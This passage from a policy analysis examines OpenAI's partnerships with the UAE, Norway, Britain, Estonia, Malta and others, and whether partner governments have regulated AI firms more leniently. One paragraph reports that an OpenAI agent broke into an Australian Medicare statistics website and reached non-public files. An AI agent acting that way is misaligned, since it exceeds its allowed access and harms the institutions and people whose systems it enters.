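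The UAE's $10 billion is only 1.5% of what OpenAI has promised to spend, and OpenAI raised twelve times as much in March from about two dozen investors and several large technology companies. Losing the Emirati money would have been embarrassing and might have meant selling shares at a lower price, but it would hardly have stopped the company. The UAE also had the most bargaining power before it paid. This reverses the obsolescing bargain, because the government is now the investor whose money is stuck. It regains some power each time OpenAI wants more money, and OpenAI may raise up to another $9 billion in this round alone. The agreements of 2 November, as Abu Dhabi announced them, cover only where the models will be used, so there is no sign that the UAE used this power to ask for conditions on how OpenAI tests or releases them.

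The third reading seems most accurate for MGX. It owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's parent company, so no single firm can count on its loyalty. If, to use invented figures, MGX held $4 billion in each, a penalty that cut OpenAI's value by a fifth would cost the fund $800 million. If customers then moved to the other two and each gained 5%, the fund would recover half of that. An international limit on training that cut the value of all three by a fifth would cost it $2.4 billion, six times its net loss from the penalty.

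MGX's other investments strengthen this tie to the industry as a whole. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists the data-centre companies Khazna and Vantage among the 14 companies in Fund I. MGX expected the companies it owns to have contracts for more than 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, well over the size of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. It also helped buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion and is developing a campus near Paris with Nvidia, the French developer Mistral and a French state bank. All of these investments depend on AI companies continuing to buy more computing power, but very little on which companies buy it.

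Spreading money across rivals protects the fund less than the example suggests, because the firms' values often move together, as news that frightens investors in one AI company tends to frighten investors in the others. In the weeks when OpenAI had to cut its price, some investors also lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. But the two do not always move in step, since the Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

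If the third reading is right, the UAE could tolerate a fine against OpenAI fairly easily, and might even gain from one. It would have most to lose from measures that require several governments to agree, such as a shared limit on how fast the leading firms train new models.

Even without the shares, though, the UAE would have had little wish to slow the industry down. Hancock reports that it wants AI to account for 40% of its economic output by 2031, and its rulers created MGX because they had already decided that AI would be their next source of income after oil.

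## What European governments were promised and what they got

Abu Dhabi has put billions of dollars into its partnership with OpenAI, while European governments have mostly contributed ministers' time and goodwill and have received less in return. Between July and September 2025, OpenAI announced two European data-centre projects under the Stargate name, one in Norway and one in Britain. By mid-April 2026, it had given up renting directly from the Norwegian project and paused the British one.

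### Stargate Norway

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a campus near Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle, with plenty of cheap hydropower. Nscale, a London company that builds and rents out AI data centres, would design and build the campus and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. Winston & Strawn's *Nscale Forms $1 Billion AI Data Center Joint Venture with Aker* (2025) put the project's initial size at $1 billion. The partners planned 230 megawatts of capacity, with a possible expansion to 520, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

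OpenAI promised less than the project's name suggests, saying only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning one of the first customers to rent the chips. The Norwegian state wasn't a partner, but its digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, laid the foundation stone, and OpenAI said it would talk to officials about AI adoption. UiT, a university in northern Norway that signed its own agreement with the developer, named OpenAI and Microsoft as two key clients.

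Microsoft agreed in September 2025 to rent part of the site for five years for $6.2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had held talks with Nscale but never signed a contract. Microsoft took the capacity instead, which Nscale (2026) said would add more than 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips in 2027.

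OpenAI may still use the campus. It had been expected to take about half the capacity, and a spokesperson told CNBC that it would now rent through Microsoft. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* describes this as the cheaper option. This arrangement could explain why *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still listed OpenAI as a customer in September. But if OpenAI rents from Microsoft, it can leave Narvik without breaking any agreement with the site's owner or with Norway.

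The Norwegian state has since put in some money. In May 2026 Nscale (2026) announced $790 million in loans from five lenders, including Eksfin, the state's export credit agency. Eksfin's share is not public. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale USD790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) says the loans support 108 megawatts, a little under half of the planned 230. The lenders could provide another $790 million for a further 115 megawatts but have not committed to it.

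Eksfin therefore has a stake in the campus but almost none in OpenAI. Nscale presumably plans to repay the loans from its tenants' rent, and the main tenant is Microsoft, so Eksfin would probably still get its money back if Norway fined OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* found no operating buildings in satellite images from July 2026. It projected that two buildings, with a combined 92 megawatts, would be running by the end of the year. That would be 40% of the promised power, and even this looks optimistic, because the contractor has agreements for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and plans to finish in 2027.

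The shortfall in computing may be smaller than the shortfall in power, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI expects the chips running on those 92 megawatts to do as much computing as 265,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. Norway could end up with a very large AI data centre, but it would be about a year late and rented mostly to a different American company.

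### Stargate UK

The British project never reached construction. The plan, announced in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, was to install 8,000 chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 eventually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Quinn's *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK* reports that up to 8,000 were due in the first three months of 2026. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* says the project was based on a memorandum of understanding with the government. The government's main visible contribution was to make the area around North Tyneside and Blyth an "AI growth zone", a status meant to speed up planning permission and grid connections.

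On 9 April 2026, with the first quarter over, OpenAI paused the project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that the company said it would proceed under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy". The regulatory complaint was about copyright, which determines what AI developers may train on. Bloomberg also linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to control spending before going public. British electricity was already expensive in September 2025, so a change in OpenAI's finances probably explains the timing better. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, and there was no capacity for another company to take over.

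In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). Documents the newspaper obtained through freedom-of-information requests showed no meeting between the local authorities in North Tyneside and either OpenAI or Nscale. Nvidia met the regional authority five months after the announcement. Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had been to the area.

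ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports more of the Guardian's findings. Of the £30 billion in potential investment that the government publicised, £20 billion was purely hypothetical. People familiar with the preparations said that officials had hurriedly approached the companies before President Trump's visit because they needed something big to announce. One source claimed that the government had practically forced Nscale to take part.

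These sources are anonymous, and some seem keen to blame the government for the failure. If they are roughly right, though, British ministers went looking for a firm to appear alongside, and OpenAI agreed to something that required very little of it. Critics of the industry tend to describe such deals as starting the other way, with the firm approaching the government.

A paused project can still affect a government's decisions, because OpenAI has named the conditions under which it might return. To use invented figures, suppose the project would be worth £500 million to the region, and ministers think looser copyright rules would raise the chance of getting it from 10% to 30%. Loosening the rules would then be worth £100 million to them, even though OpenAI has built nothing. But ministers who have already been let down once may think the chance of a return is close to zero whatever they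 do.

Microsoft also withdrew in October from a planned Nscale data centre in Loughton, north-east of London, that was separate from Stargate UK, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Seglsten's *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a long delay in getting electricity to the site. Seglsten adds that Microsoft turned down an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas, so its pullback from Nscale was not limited to Britain.

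### Chatbots for German offices and Estonian schools

Software is much easier to deliver than a data centre, but the results still vary. The German project is more an offer from companies to public bodies than an agreement with the German state. SAP, the country's largest software company, announced it with OpenAI and Microsoft and planned to launch it in 2026 (SAP, 2025). Public employees would use OpenAI's models through SAP's Delos Cloud. TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI* reports that research institutions could also use the service, and that SAP had committed to adding chips to meet demand.

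As of early December 2026, the companies do not seem to have announced a launch. The service may have started quietly, or it may start late. Either way, the companies have paid the known costs so far, and German agencies that never started using the service would lose nothing if it failed.

Estonia has the clearest record of delivery. ChatGPT Edu reached 30,000 people there in its first year, about 2% of the population and a much larger share of those in upper secondary schools and universities. They use it within a national programme, AI Leap, which grew out of President Alar Karis's call to use AI "not the most, but the smartest way". According to OpenAI, AI Leap aims to give every teacher and secondary-school student equal access to AI tools. The programme's chief executive, Ivo Visak, says it is studying the risks as well as the benefits.

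AI Leap is an Estonian programme with its own management and research, so it should be able to continue if it changes supplier. If it found that another company's chatbot taught mathematics better, it could recommend switching without admitting that the policy had failed. That would be harder for a minister who had named the programme after one company's product, as in "ChatGPT for Estonia".

Greece is also in the first group of education partners, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for Greek schools. The programme usually begins with teachers and small pilots. If it did so in Greece, OpenAI may have kept its promise, but few pupils would notice if the tool disappeared.

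### Malta's free licences

Malta's programme, AI for All, began in May 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that citizens and residents registered with the country's online identity system get a free year of ChatGPT Plus if they complete an AI literacy course designed by the University of Malta. The course covers what AI can and cannot do and how to use it responsibly.

Neither the price the government pays nor the number of people who have finished the course seems to be public. ChatGPT Plus has long cost about $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year. If 100,000 people, somewhat under a fifth of the population, took up the offer, a year of licences at that price would cost $24 million. That is a rough upper estimate, because the government surely negotiated a discount, and OpenAI may well have given the licences away to win new customers.

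The licences expire after 12 months, so the first users will lose theirs from about May 2027. Malta can let the offer lapse without cancelling anything. But some of those users will be voters who have had the paid version for a year, and the government will have to either tell them to pay or cover the bill itself. OpenAI benefits either way, since people used to the paid version are more likely to buy it.

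Malta could keep the course and let people choose among several companies' chatbots in the second year. That would probably cost no more than renewing with OpenAI, and most of what the course teaches applies to any chatbot.

### Mistral, the French campus and the EU's computers

Some European projects are meant to reduce reliance on American model developers. Many centre on Mistral, the French company that makes Europe's best-known models. In September 2025 Mistral announced that it had raised about €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). The Dutch company ASML bought about 11% of it. In November 2026 OpenAI was worth roughly a hundred times Mistral's September 2025 valuation, though Mistral's value may have risen in between.

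Mistral's supporters want governments to buy from it. Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German technology association Bitkom, told Kaufmann that European AI companies need the state as an "anchor customer". In Britain, Turobov has proposed reserving a growing share of public AI purchases outside defence for British-owned firms, arguing that a government that can use AI only on one vendor's terms has merely "rented access". France already does some of this. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the military use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Such agreements usually set terms for later orders without obliging the buyer to spend a fixed sum.

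The campus near Paris that MGX is developing with Mistral, Nvidia and a French state bank is much larger. France and the UAE spoke of €30 billion to €50 billion when they announced their partnership in February 2025. The developers later said they planned to build 1.4 gigawatts and open the first part in 2028, so it is too early to judge whether they have kept their word. The campus is intended to strengthen Mistral, a French developer, but it relies on money from MGX, which also owns shares in Mistral's main competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic.

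The European Union also funds its own computing. Its "AI factories" give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers, and it plans much larger "gigafactories". OpenAI said in 2025 that it had expressed interest in joining consortia for these. The programme is intended partly to make Europe less reliant on American AI, so OpenAI would be an odd member, but a consortium that needs a large paying customer might welcome the company.

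All of these projects need American chips. Nvidia supplies them at Narvik, was to supply them in north-east England, and is a partner in the French campus. The EU's flagship supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Leicht told Reed that Nvidia would be happy to sell to a large European project because it does not want to depend on one or two buyers, but that the US government would be less enthusiastic.

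Relying on American chips is still safer in one respect than relying on an American model. If Washington stopped sales of new chips to Europe, those already in Mistral's data centres would presumably keep running, and a French ministry would have years to look for replacements. A ministry that used only an American model could lose access the day the model was suspended. Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence similarly argues that Mistral's advantages could lie in control over infrastructure and data, even if it does not overtake American developers in the short term.

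### The deals side by side

| Deal | Legal form | Money committed | Running by late 2026 | Duration | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Norway | Company project; OpenAI never signed for capacity | State: part of a $790 million loan. Microsoft: at least $6.2 billion. OpenAI: none directly | Nothing in July; 92 MW projected for the end of the year | Microsoft's first contract: five years | None needed for OpenAI; Microsoft's not public |
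| Stargate UK | Memorandum of understanding | No binding sum known on either side | Nothing | None set | OpenAI paused it by a public statement |
| OpenAI for Germany | Partnership between companies | State: none known. SAP: additional chips | No launch known | Not public | Not public |
| Estonian schools | Partnership with the government | Not public | ChatGPT Edu, more than 30,000 people in the first year | Not public | Not public |
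| Greek schools | Partnership with the government | Not public | No figures | Not public | Not public |
| Malta's AI for All | Agreement with the government | Not public | Licences since May 2026 | One year per person | Each licence expires |
| Campus near Paris | Joint project of MGX, Mistral, Nvidia and a state bank | €30–50 billion announced by France and the UAE, not all of it binding | Nothing known | Not public | Not public |
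| EU gigafactories | EU funding programme | €10 billion in public money on offer | Nothing known | Varies by project | Not yet known |

The gaps in the table matter because a contract with secret terms could bind a government for ten years or let it leave next month. Estonia's contract could contain generous rights that nobody has published. But where the terms are known, in Norway, Britain and Malta, OpenAI or the government can leave at little direct cost.

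### Weak commitments on both sides

This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that hosting a campus gives a European government power over OpenAI. In Vernon's bargain, the host gains the advantage only after the company has spent money it can't recover, and OpenAI never reached that point in either country. Britain could refuse planning permission for Stargate UK, but OpenAI has already stopped work on it, so threatening to refuse adds nothing to p in the model from the co-optation case.

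The leverage view is more plausible for the companies that have spent money at Narvik. Nscale needs far more electricity than it has. Fenstad reports that it is in the queue at Statnett, Norway's state-owned grid operator, for 1 gigawatt at a site in Helgeland and another 140 megawatts near Narvik. The government could set conditions on large new connections if it changed the rules for everyone in the queue. But Nscale rents out chips and does not train frontier models. It could agree to sell Norwegian start-ups cheap computing time, but not to let Norwegian experts test OpenAI's next model.

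Leicht's plan to trade computing power for access has a similar problem in Norway. The plan relies on the firm having a lot to lose in the host country, but if OpenAI rents its Norwegian capacity from Microsoft, it can move to another Microsoft data centre, and Microsoft or Nscale would bear most of the loss.

The co-optation view does not fit these deals much better. Britain has no shares in Stargate UK and has made no loan to it, and ministers have got some embarrassment instead of the political credit they hoped for. The German state has little to protect, and Norway's loan ties it to a data centre that can change tenants. With so little at stake, a European government that decided to leave OpenAI alone would probably have another reason, such as fear of Washington or a wish to attract investment generally.

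The British pause does not prove, however, that governments remain independent of AI firms. The government lost a project it had advertised, and other ministers who want a campus can see that OpenAI complained about copyright rules when it paused the project. A firm that commits little can make the same complaint in several countries at once and build wherever it gets the best response.

The co-optation view could gain ground in schools and offices. OpenAI has delivered more software than buildings in Europe, and software adds mainly to D, the harm from losing a service. D is still small in Greece and probably manageable in Estonia, where AI Leap could change supplier. D would grow if pupils' records and teachers' lesson plans moved into the product, which could happen without a new agreement for a parliament to debate.

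The European record partly supports the argument that these deals bring access. Estonian students and Maltese residents got good models, along with training that many of them would not have sought out. But people in both countries could already buy ChatGPT, and the agreements just made it cheaper and easier to use. The promised data centres might have given Britain or Norway more secure access, but they mostly went to other tenants or did not materialise.

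France may have more at stake than any of OpenAI's European partners. If the campus near Paris goes ahead, a French state bank will gain or lose money depending on how it performs, and the French armed forces will use models from Mistral, the campus's best-known developer. Strict rules for frontier models would then threaten French public money as well as American profits. A French government that hesitated to impose them would mainly be protecting Mistral.

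## Whether partner governments have gone easier on the firms

If the co-optation view is right, a government that signs a deal with an AI firm should afterwards be slower to restrain it. There is little sign of this so far, but OpenAI's oldest deal with a government was signed only about a year and a half ago, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in so short a period.

### What would count as evidence

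A researcher would first look for a government that went easier on a firm after signing a deal with it. Because governments change their minds for many reasons, the researcher would also need to know how similar governments without a deal treated the firm over the same period, and how the partner government treated the firm's rivals.

Suppose someone counted how many of every ten serious complaints about an AI firm led to a formal inquiry. The figures are invented.

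| Inquiries per ten serious complaints | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Partner government, against its partner firm | 4 | 1 |
| Partner government, against the firm's rivals | 4 | 3 |
| Similar government without a deal, against the same firm | 4 | 3 |

The partner government opened three fewer inquiries into its partner firm. But it also opened one fewer into that firm's rivals, and the government without a deal opened one fewer too. The deal could therefore explain a drop of two inquiries, rather than all three.

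Comparing a government's treatment of a firm with its treatment of rivals can also hide leniency. If Emirati officials wanted to protect MGX's investments, for example, they would go easy on all the rival developers it has backed, and the comparison would show no favouritism.

A single document, such as an email in which a minister drops a rule to save a data centre, could be stronger evidence than these counts. No such document seems to have become public, even among the Guardian's papers on Stargate UK.

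### Other reasons a partner might look lenient

Governments that dislike strict AI rules may be quicker to sign AI partnerships. Chile's AI bill has been before its legislature since 2024. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) consulted two Chilean experts for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The experts expected the bill to go no further in its present form and noted that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. The memorandum with OpenAI came eight months later, so it cannot have caused that reluctance.

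Firms also choose which governments to partner with. Nichols (2026), in *OpenAI managing director says Canada an “obvious place” for data centre*, reports that George Osborne, who runs OpenAI for Countries, said the firm needs stable places with a predictable future for projects as long and costly as data centres. He praised Canada for having "a can-do attitude at the moment". If OpenAI builds where officials are already accommodating, its host governments will look lenient even if hosting the data centres doesn't change how they treat the firm.

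The United States puts trade pressure on partners and non-partners alike. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies to restart trade talks with Washington, and no AI deal was involved. In the model from the co-optation case, H, the harm from home-state retaliation, accounts for Canada's decision, and S and D are close to zero.

Many governments without a deal have also become less keen to regulate AI since 2024, so a partner that drops a bill may only be following the wider trend.

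These confounds mostly make co-optation look stronger than it is, but anticipation makes it look weaker. A government that hopes for a campus may go easier on the firms before it signs, and comparing its conduct before and after the deal would then show no change. If non-partners also hope for campuses, they make a poor comparison group.

### The rules of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the best available comparison of the rules themselves. They studied 19 countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a developer at the frontier. (They count France and Canada because Mistral and Cohere train smaller models than the leading American firms do.) Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI, the broad class of models that includes those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They found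 101 relevant documents and coded each provision under four headings:

- assessing large-scale risks;
- evaluating models and checking claims about them;
- banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

They also recorded where a country had nothing, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

Most governments have many provisions on AI but can enforce few of them. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and 90 let the organisation responsible for a system do the assessment itself. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes.

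Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide duties that apply to model developers. The paper is inconsistent about how far South Korea's duties go. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, but a later section counts Article 30 of the Korean law as such a requirement.

The table below groups the 19 countries by whether OpenAI listed them as partners when the research ended. It credits Germany and France with EU law, which applies to them directly.

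| | OpenAI partners | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Australia, Germany, Singapore, South Korea, UAE, UK | Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Some provision under all four headings | 5 of 6 | 5 of 13 |
| Binding duty to assess large-scale risks | 3 of 6 | 2 of 13 |
| Binding, economy-wide duties that reach developers | 2 of 6 | 1 of 13 |

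On paper, the partners regulate AI more than the other countries do, the opposite of what a simple version of the co-optation view predicts, but the difference means little. If the ten countries with full coverage were picked at random, they would include at least five of the six partners about one time in eleven. The partners are also richer on average, and rich countries have more officials to write AI rules and more to offer OpenAI.

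The classification of some countries is also debatable. Chile switched columns in November. Germany's partnership is an agreement between companies, and without Germany, South Korea would be the only country in the partner column with binding duties that apply to developers. Several of the "others" have large arrangements with Nvidia or Microsoft.

A bigger problem is that the study covers a single moment. It could show that South Korea has strict rules and a deal, but not whether the deal made the rules milder than they would otherwise have been. Schwab and colleagues also coded what the texts require, not whether anyone enforces them. A co-opted government could much more easily leave a law unenforced than repeal it. Rules can also be stricter in practice than on paper. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it is not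 legally binding.

### Britain

At first glance, Britain seems to be the clearest case of a partner government going easier on AI firms. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By October 2026 there was still no bill, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

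The order of events weakens this reading. Ministers had begun to delay the bill by early 2025, and press reports at the time linked the delay to a wish to stay close to the new Trump administration. The government did not sign its memorandum with OpenAI until that July. Its agreement with Anthropic is harder to rule out as an influence, because it dates from February, about when the delay became public. But that agreement included no campus or investment, and fear of Washington seems a better explanation.

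Narayan's reasons are not very convincing. He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, called this an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit but is probably not committing a crime. A developer that trains abroad may avoid even the lawsuit. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator but dropped the claim about training, because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

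A law on frontier models would mostly cover models built elsewhere and used in Britain, which Narayan's argument does not address. A minister who gives a weak reason may have a stronger one he prefers not to share. That reason could be the partnership with OpenAI, but it could as easily be trade, a crowded legislative timetable or a belief that a bill would do little good.

The UK government moved away from the AI firms' position on copyright after signing with them. In December 2024 it had favoured letting developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers organised against this and prevailed over the firms. By March 2026 ministers had abandoned the preference, even though they risked losing a campus. OpenAI paused Stargate UK the next month and cited regulation among its reasons.

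Britain has also been willing to regulate chatbots. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. A month later the government said it would bring all AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, under the illegal-content duties of its online safety law, with no exception for partner firms. Grok's conduct is enough to explain the inquiry, although investigating a rival of OpenAI and not OpenAI itself is also consistent with favouritism.

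The pressure to do more has since grown. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to develop a global AI code, and Breese reports growing calls for a law on frontier models. In October HM Treasury announced a package meant partly to help British AI firms expand (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the package works, ministers may have more reason to protect those firms than to protect OpenAI.

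### What OpenAI asked of the European Union

OpenAI tried to shape European rules well before it had any country programme. In 2022 it told EU officials that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself a high-risk system. If officials had agreed, the model would have stayed out of the AI Act's strictest category.

OpenAI's later requests are more about selling AI than avoiding rules. Its *EU Economic Blueprint*, from April 2025, asked the EU to expand its computing capacity by at least 300% by 2030, set up a €1 billion fund for AI pilot projects and teach basic AI skills to 100 million Europeans. It also asked for simpler rules that were the same in every member state. *Hacktivate AI*, OpenAI's October 2025 paper with the lobby group Allied for Startups, proposed personal training accounts for workers and a hub to help public bodies share AI tools.

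A government that granted all this would become a much bigger customer without repealing any laws. Most of the requests, if granted, would raise D, the model's term for the harm from losing the service, whether or not OpenAI intended that. Many of them might also be good for Europeans.

### The AI Act's timetable

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone much of the AI Act. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. The proposal would delay them to no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. By then Germany, Estonia and Greece had partnerships with OpenAI, so the timing fits the co-optation view.

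But calls for delay came from well beyond OpenAI's partners. The prime minister of Sweden, which is not a partner, had called for a pause in June. Airbus, ASML and Mistral had asked for a two-year pause in an open letter in July, and ASML and Mistral wanted relief for European industry. The American government was also complaining loudly about European technology rules.

The postponement also left in place the duties that matter most to OpenAI, the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. OpenAI had agreed to follow the code of practice that explains how to comply with them, while Meta had refused.

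Schwab and colleagues report that the same package of amendments removed the Commission's power to make such a code generally valid. The code's detailed safety measures therefore bind only the companies that signed it. This loosens the rules, but it helps Meta, which didn't sign, more than OpenAI, so the EU probably didn't intend it as a reward for OpenAI's partnerships with member governments.

Also in November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether the practices of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses limit competition, as Chatham House notes. Worry about relying on American clouds was part of the reason for the inquiries, which suggests that dependence can provoke scrutiny as well as discourage it. Scrutiny is also easier for the Commission because it regulates these suppliers but does not buy for national ministries.

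Courts are even less involved in the deals. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics, less than two months after SAP announced OpenAI for Germany.

### South Korea and the UAE

South Korea's parliament passed the country's AI law in December 2024. The government signed a deal with OpenAI in October 2025, and the law still took effect in January 2026, on the date set before the deal. A government under OpenAI's influence might have postponed it. The EU was postponing part of its own AI law at the time.

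The ministry did promise not to impose fines for at least the first year. This grace period also covers Korean developers, who had complained about the law too, so it is weak evidence of favouritism towards OpenAI. South Korea was also negotiating with Washington at the time, and promised in November 2025 that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies.

The ministry's decisions after the grace period ends will be more informative. If it begins to fine Korean firms but repeatedly spares OpenAI, there will be some data for comparing its treatment of OpenAI with its treatment of rivals.

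Leniency is hard to detect in the UAE because it had no binding rules for model developers before its deal, and so none to relax. It should otherwise be the best place to look, since it is the partner with the most to lose. Schwab and colleagues found only guidance and strategy documents there on assessing AI risks. In 2026 the central bank told the financial firms it supervises to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is a small move towards stricter oversight after the deal, although it concerns banks' safety more than OpenAI's conduct.

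### Australia and Canada after an accident

Australia and Canada come closest to a fair comparison. They are similar countries, and in 2026 each had a serious public grievance against OpenAI, but only Australia had signed a partnership with the firm.

The Australian government published a national AI plan on 2 December 2025 that dropped the mandatory safety rules it had proposed the year before. OpenAI announced its Australian programme within days. The timing is the most suspicious of any case, because ministers presumably knew about the coming investment while they were finishing the plan. However, the Productivity Commission, the government's own economic adviser, had urged it that August to hold off on the rules, and Australian businesses wanted the same. Australia had also recently refused to let AI developers train freely on copyrighted work, a permission OpenAI would have liked.

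In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach in late September, expressed "extreme concern" and criticised OpenAI's response, according to Coker and ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that he also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive and that the government began checking whether the agent had breached other systems.

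The Australian government criticised OpenAI on television. But three months passed between the break-in and the disclosure, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts, describes delays and worries in Canberra. Officials may have been protecting the partnership, or they may have been slow to work out what had happened. Australia does not appear to have fined OpenAI or suspended any of its plans.

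Canada had a more serious grievance. On 10 February 2026 there was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse connected with violence, but had not told the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* describes what followed. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the firm's leaders to Ottawa, but the meeting disappointed ministers. The justice minister threatened a new law. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI wrote that under its tightened rules it would now report such an account to the police, and promised Canadian police a direct contact.

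Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman later apologised to the town in a letter to its local newspaper. Canada had no campus or national contract to use as leverage, but public anger and a credible threat to legislate quickly changed the firm's conduct.

In May the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial commissioners found that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it trained its early models. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* says the firm had collected too much personal information, some of it about children, without valid consent. The federal office accepted OpenAI's promises to improve, while British Columbia and Alberta considered the complaint unresolved. The summary mentions no fine, but OpenAI must report its progress every quarter.

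On 10 June the Canadian government introduced a bill that covers AI chatbots. The bill would require operators to assess and reduce the risk of harm, protect children and publish safety plans (Government of Canada, 2026). A new regulator could inspect operators and impose penalties.

So Canada, which had no deal, took more action against OpenAI than Australia, which had one. This is about the best evidence for the co-optation view among these cases, but it is weak. A mass shooting puts far more pressure on a government than a break-in at a statistics website. Canada's measures also came two weeks to four months after the shooting, apart from the privacy inquiry, which was already under way. Australia's prime minister made the break-in public only ten weeks ago.

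### Courting Canada

The Canadian case could soon become more informative, because OpenAI now wants to build there. On 3 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and 20 other companies signed the government's principles for data centres, under which developers must not shift electricity costs to Canadians and must limit water use. Nichols could not establish at the time whether the principles carried any penalties (*OpenAI, Anthropic sign on to Canada’s new data centre framework*, 2026).

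Twelve days later Osborne told Bloomberg that OpenAI was looking at data-centre partnerships in Canada because of the country's energy and land. He was speaking at an investment summit in Toronto held by the prime minister, Mark Carney, and called Carney's plan for AI adoption "very impressive". The two men know each other well. As British finance minister, Osborne hired Carney in 2012 to run the Bank of England (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*).

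Nothing suggests that this friendship has softened Canadian policy. The tough measures came before it, and OpenAI had not decided on a site by mid-September. Solomon wanted "light, tight, right" regulation before the shooting and says he still does. But policy from before the friendship can now be compared with what follows. There would be stronger evidence of softening than any available today if ministers exempted chatbots from the bill, or weakened the regulator's power to punish them, while negotiating over a campus.

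Osborne is probably valuable to OpenAI because he can get meetings. He can reach a prime minister directly and knows what a finance ministry wants to hear. In Britain his connections are less useful than they look, because he was a Conservative and Labour is in power.

The worry about officials who move to the firms applies more closely to Matt Clifford. He wrote the British government's AI action plan, published in January 2025, and joined Anthropic in 2026. In an opinion article, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) complains that British start-ups will now compete against a man who was meant to champion them. The move does not show that a future job influenced Clifford's advice, and his plan promoted AI in general and gave Anthropic no special role.

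### Evidence from older industries

Research on other industries gives some idea of what to expect. *Endogenous Pollution Havens* (Cole, Elliott and Fredriksson, 2006) examines foreign investment and environmental rules in 33 countries. More foreign investment went with weaker rules where officials were easy to corrupt, and with stricter rules elsewhere. The explanation for the stricter rules is that more factories cause more pollution, so a government that cares about the public has more reason to control them.

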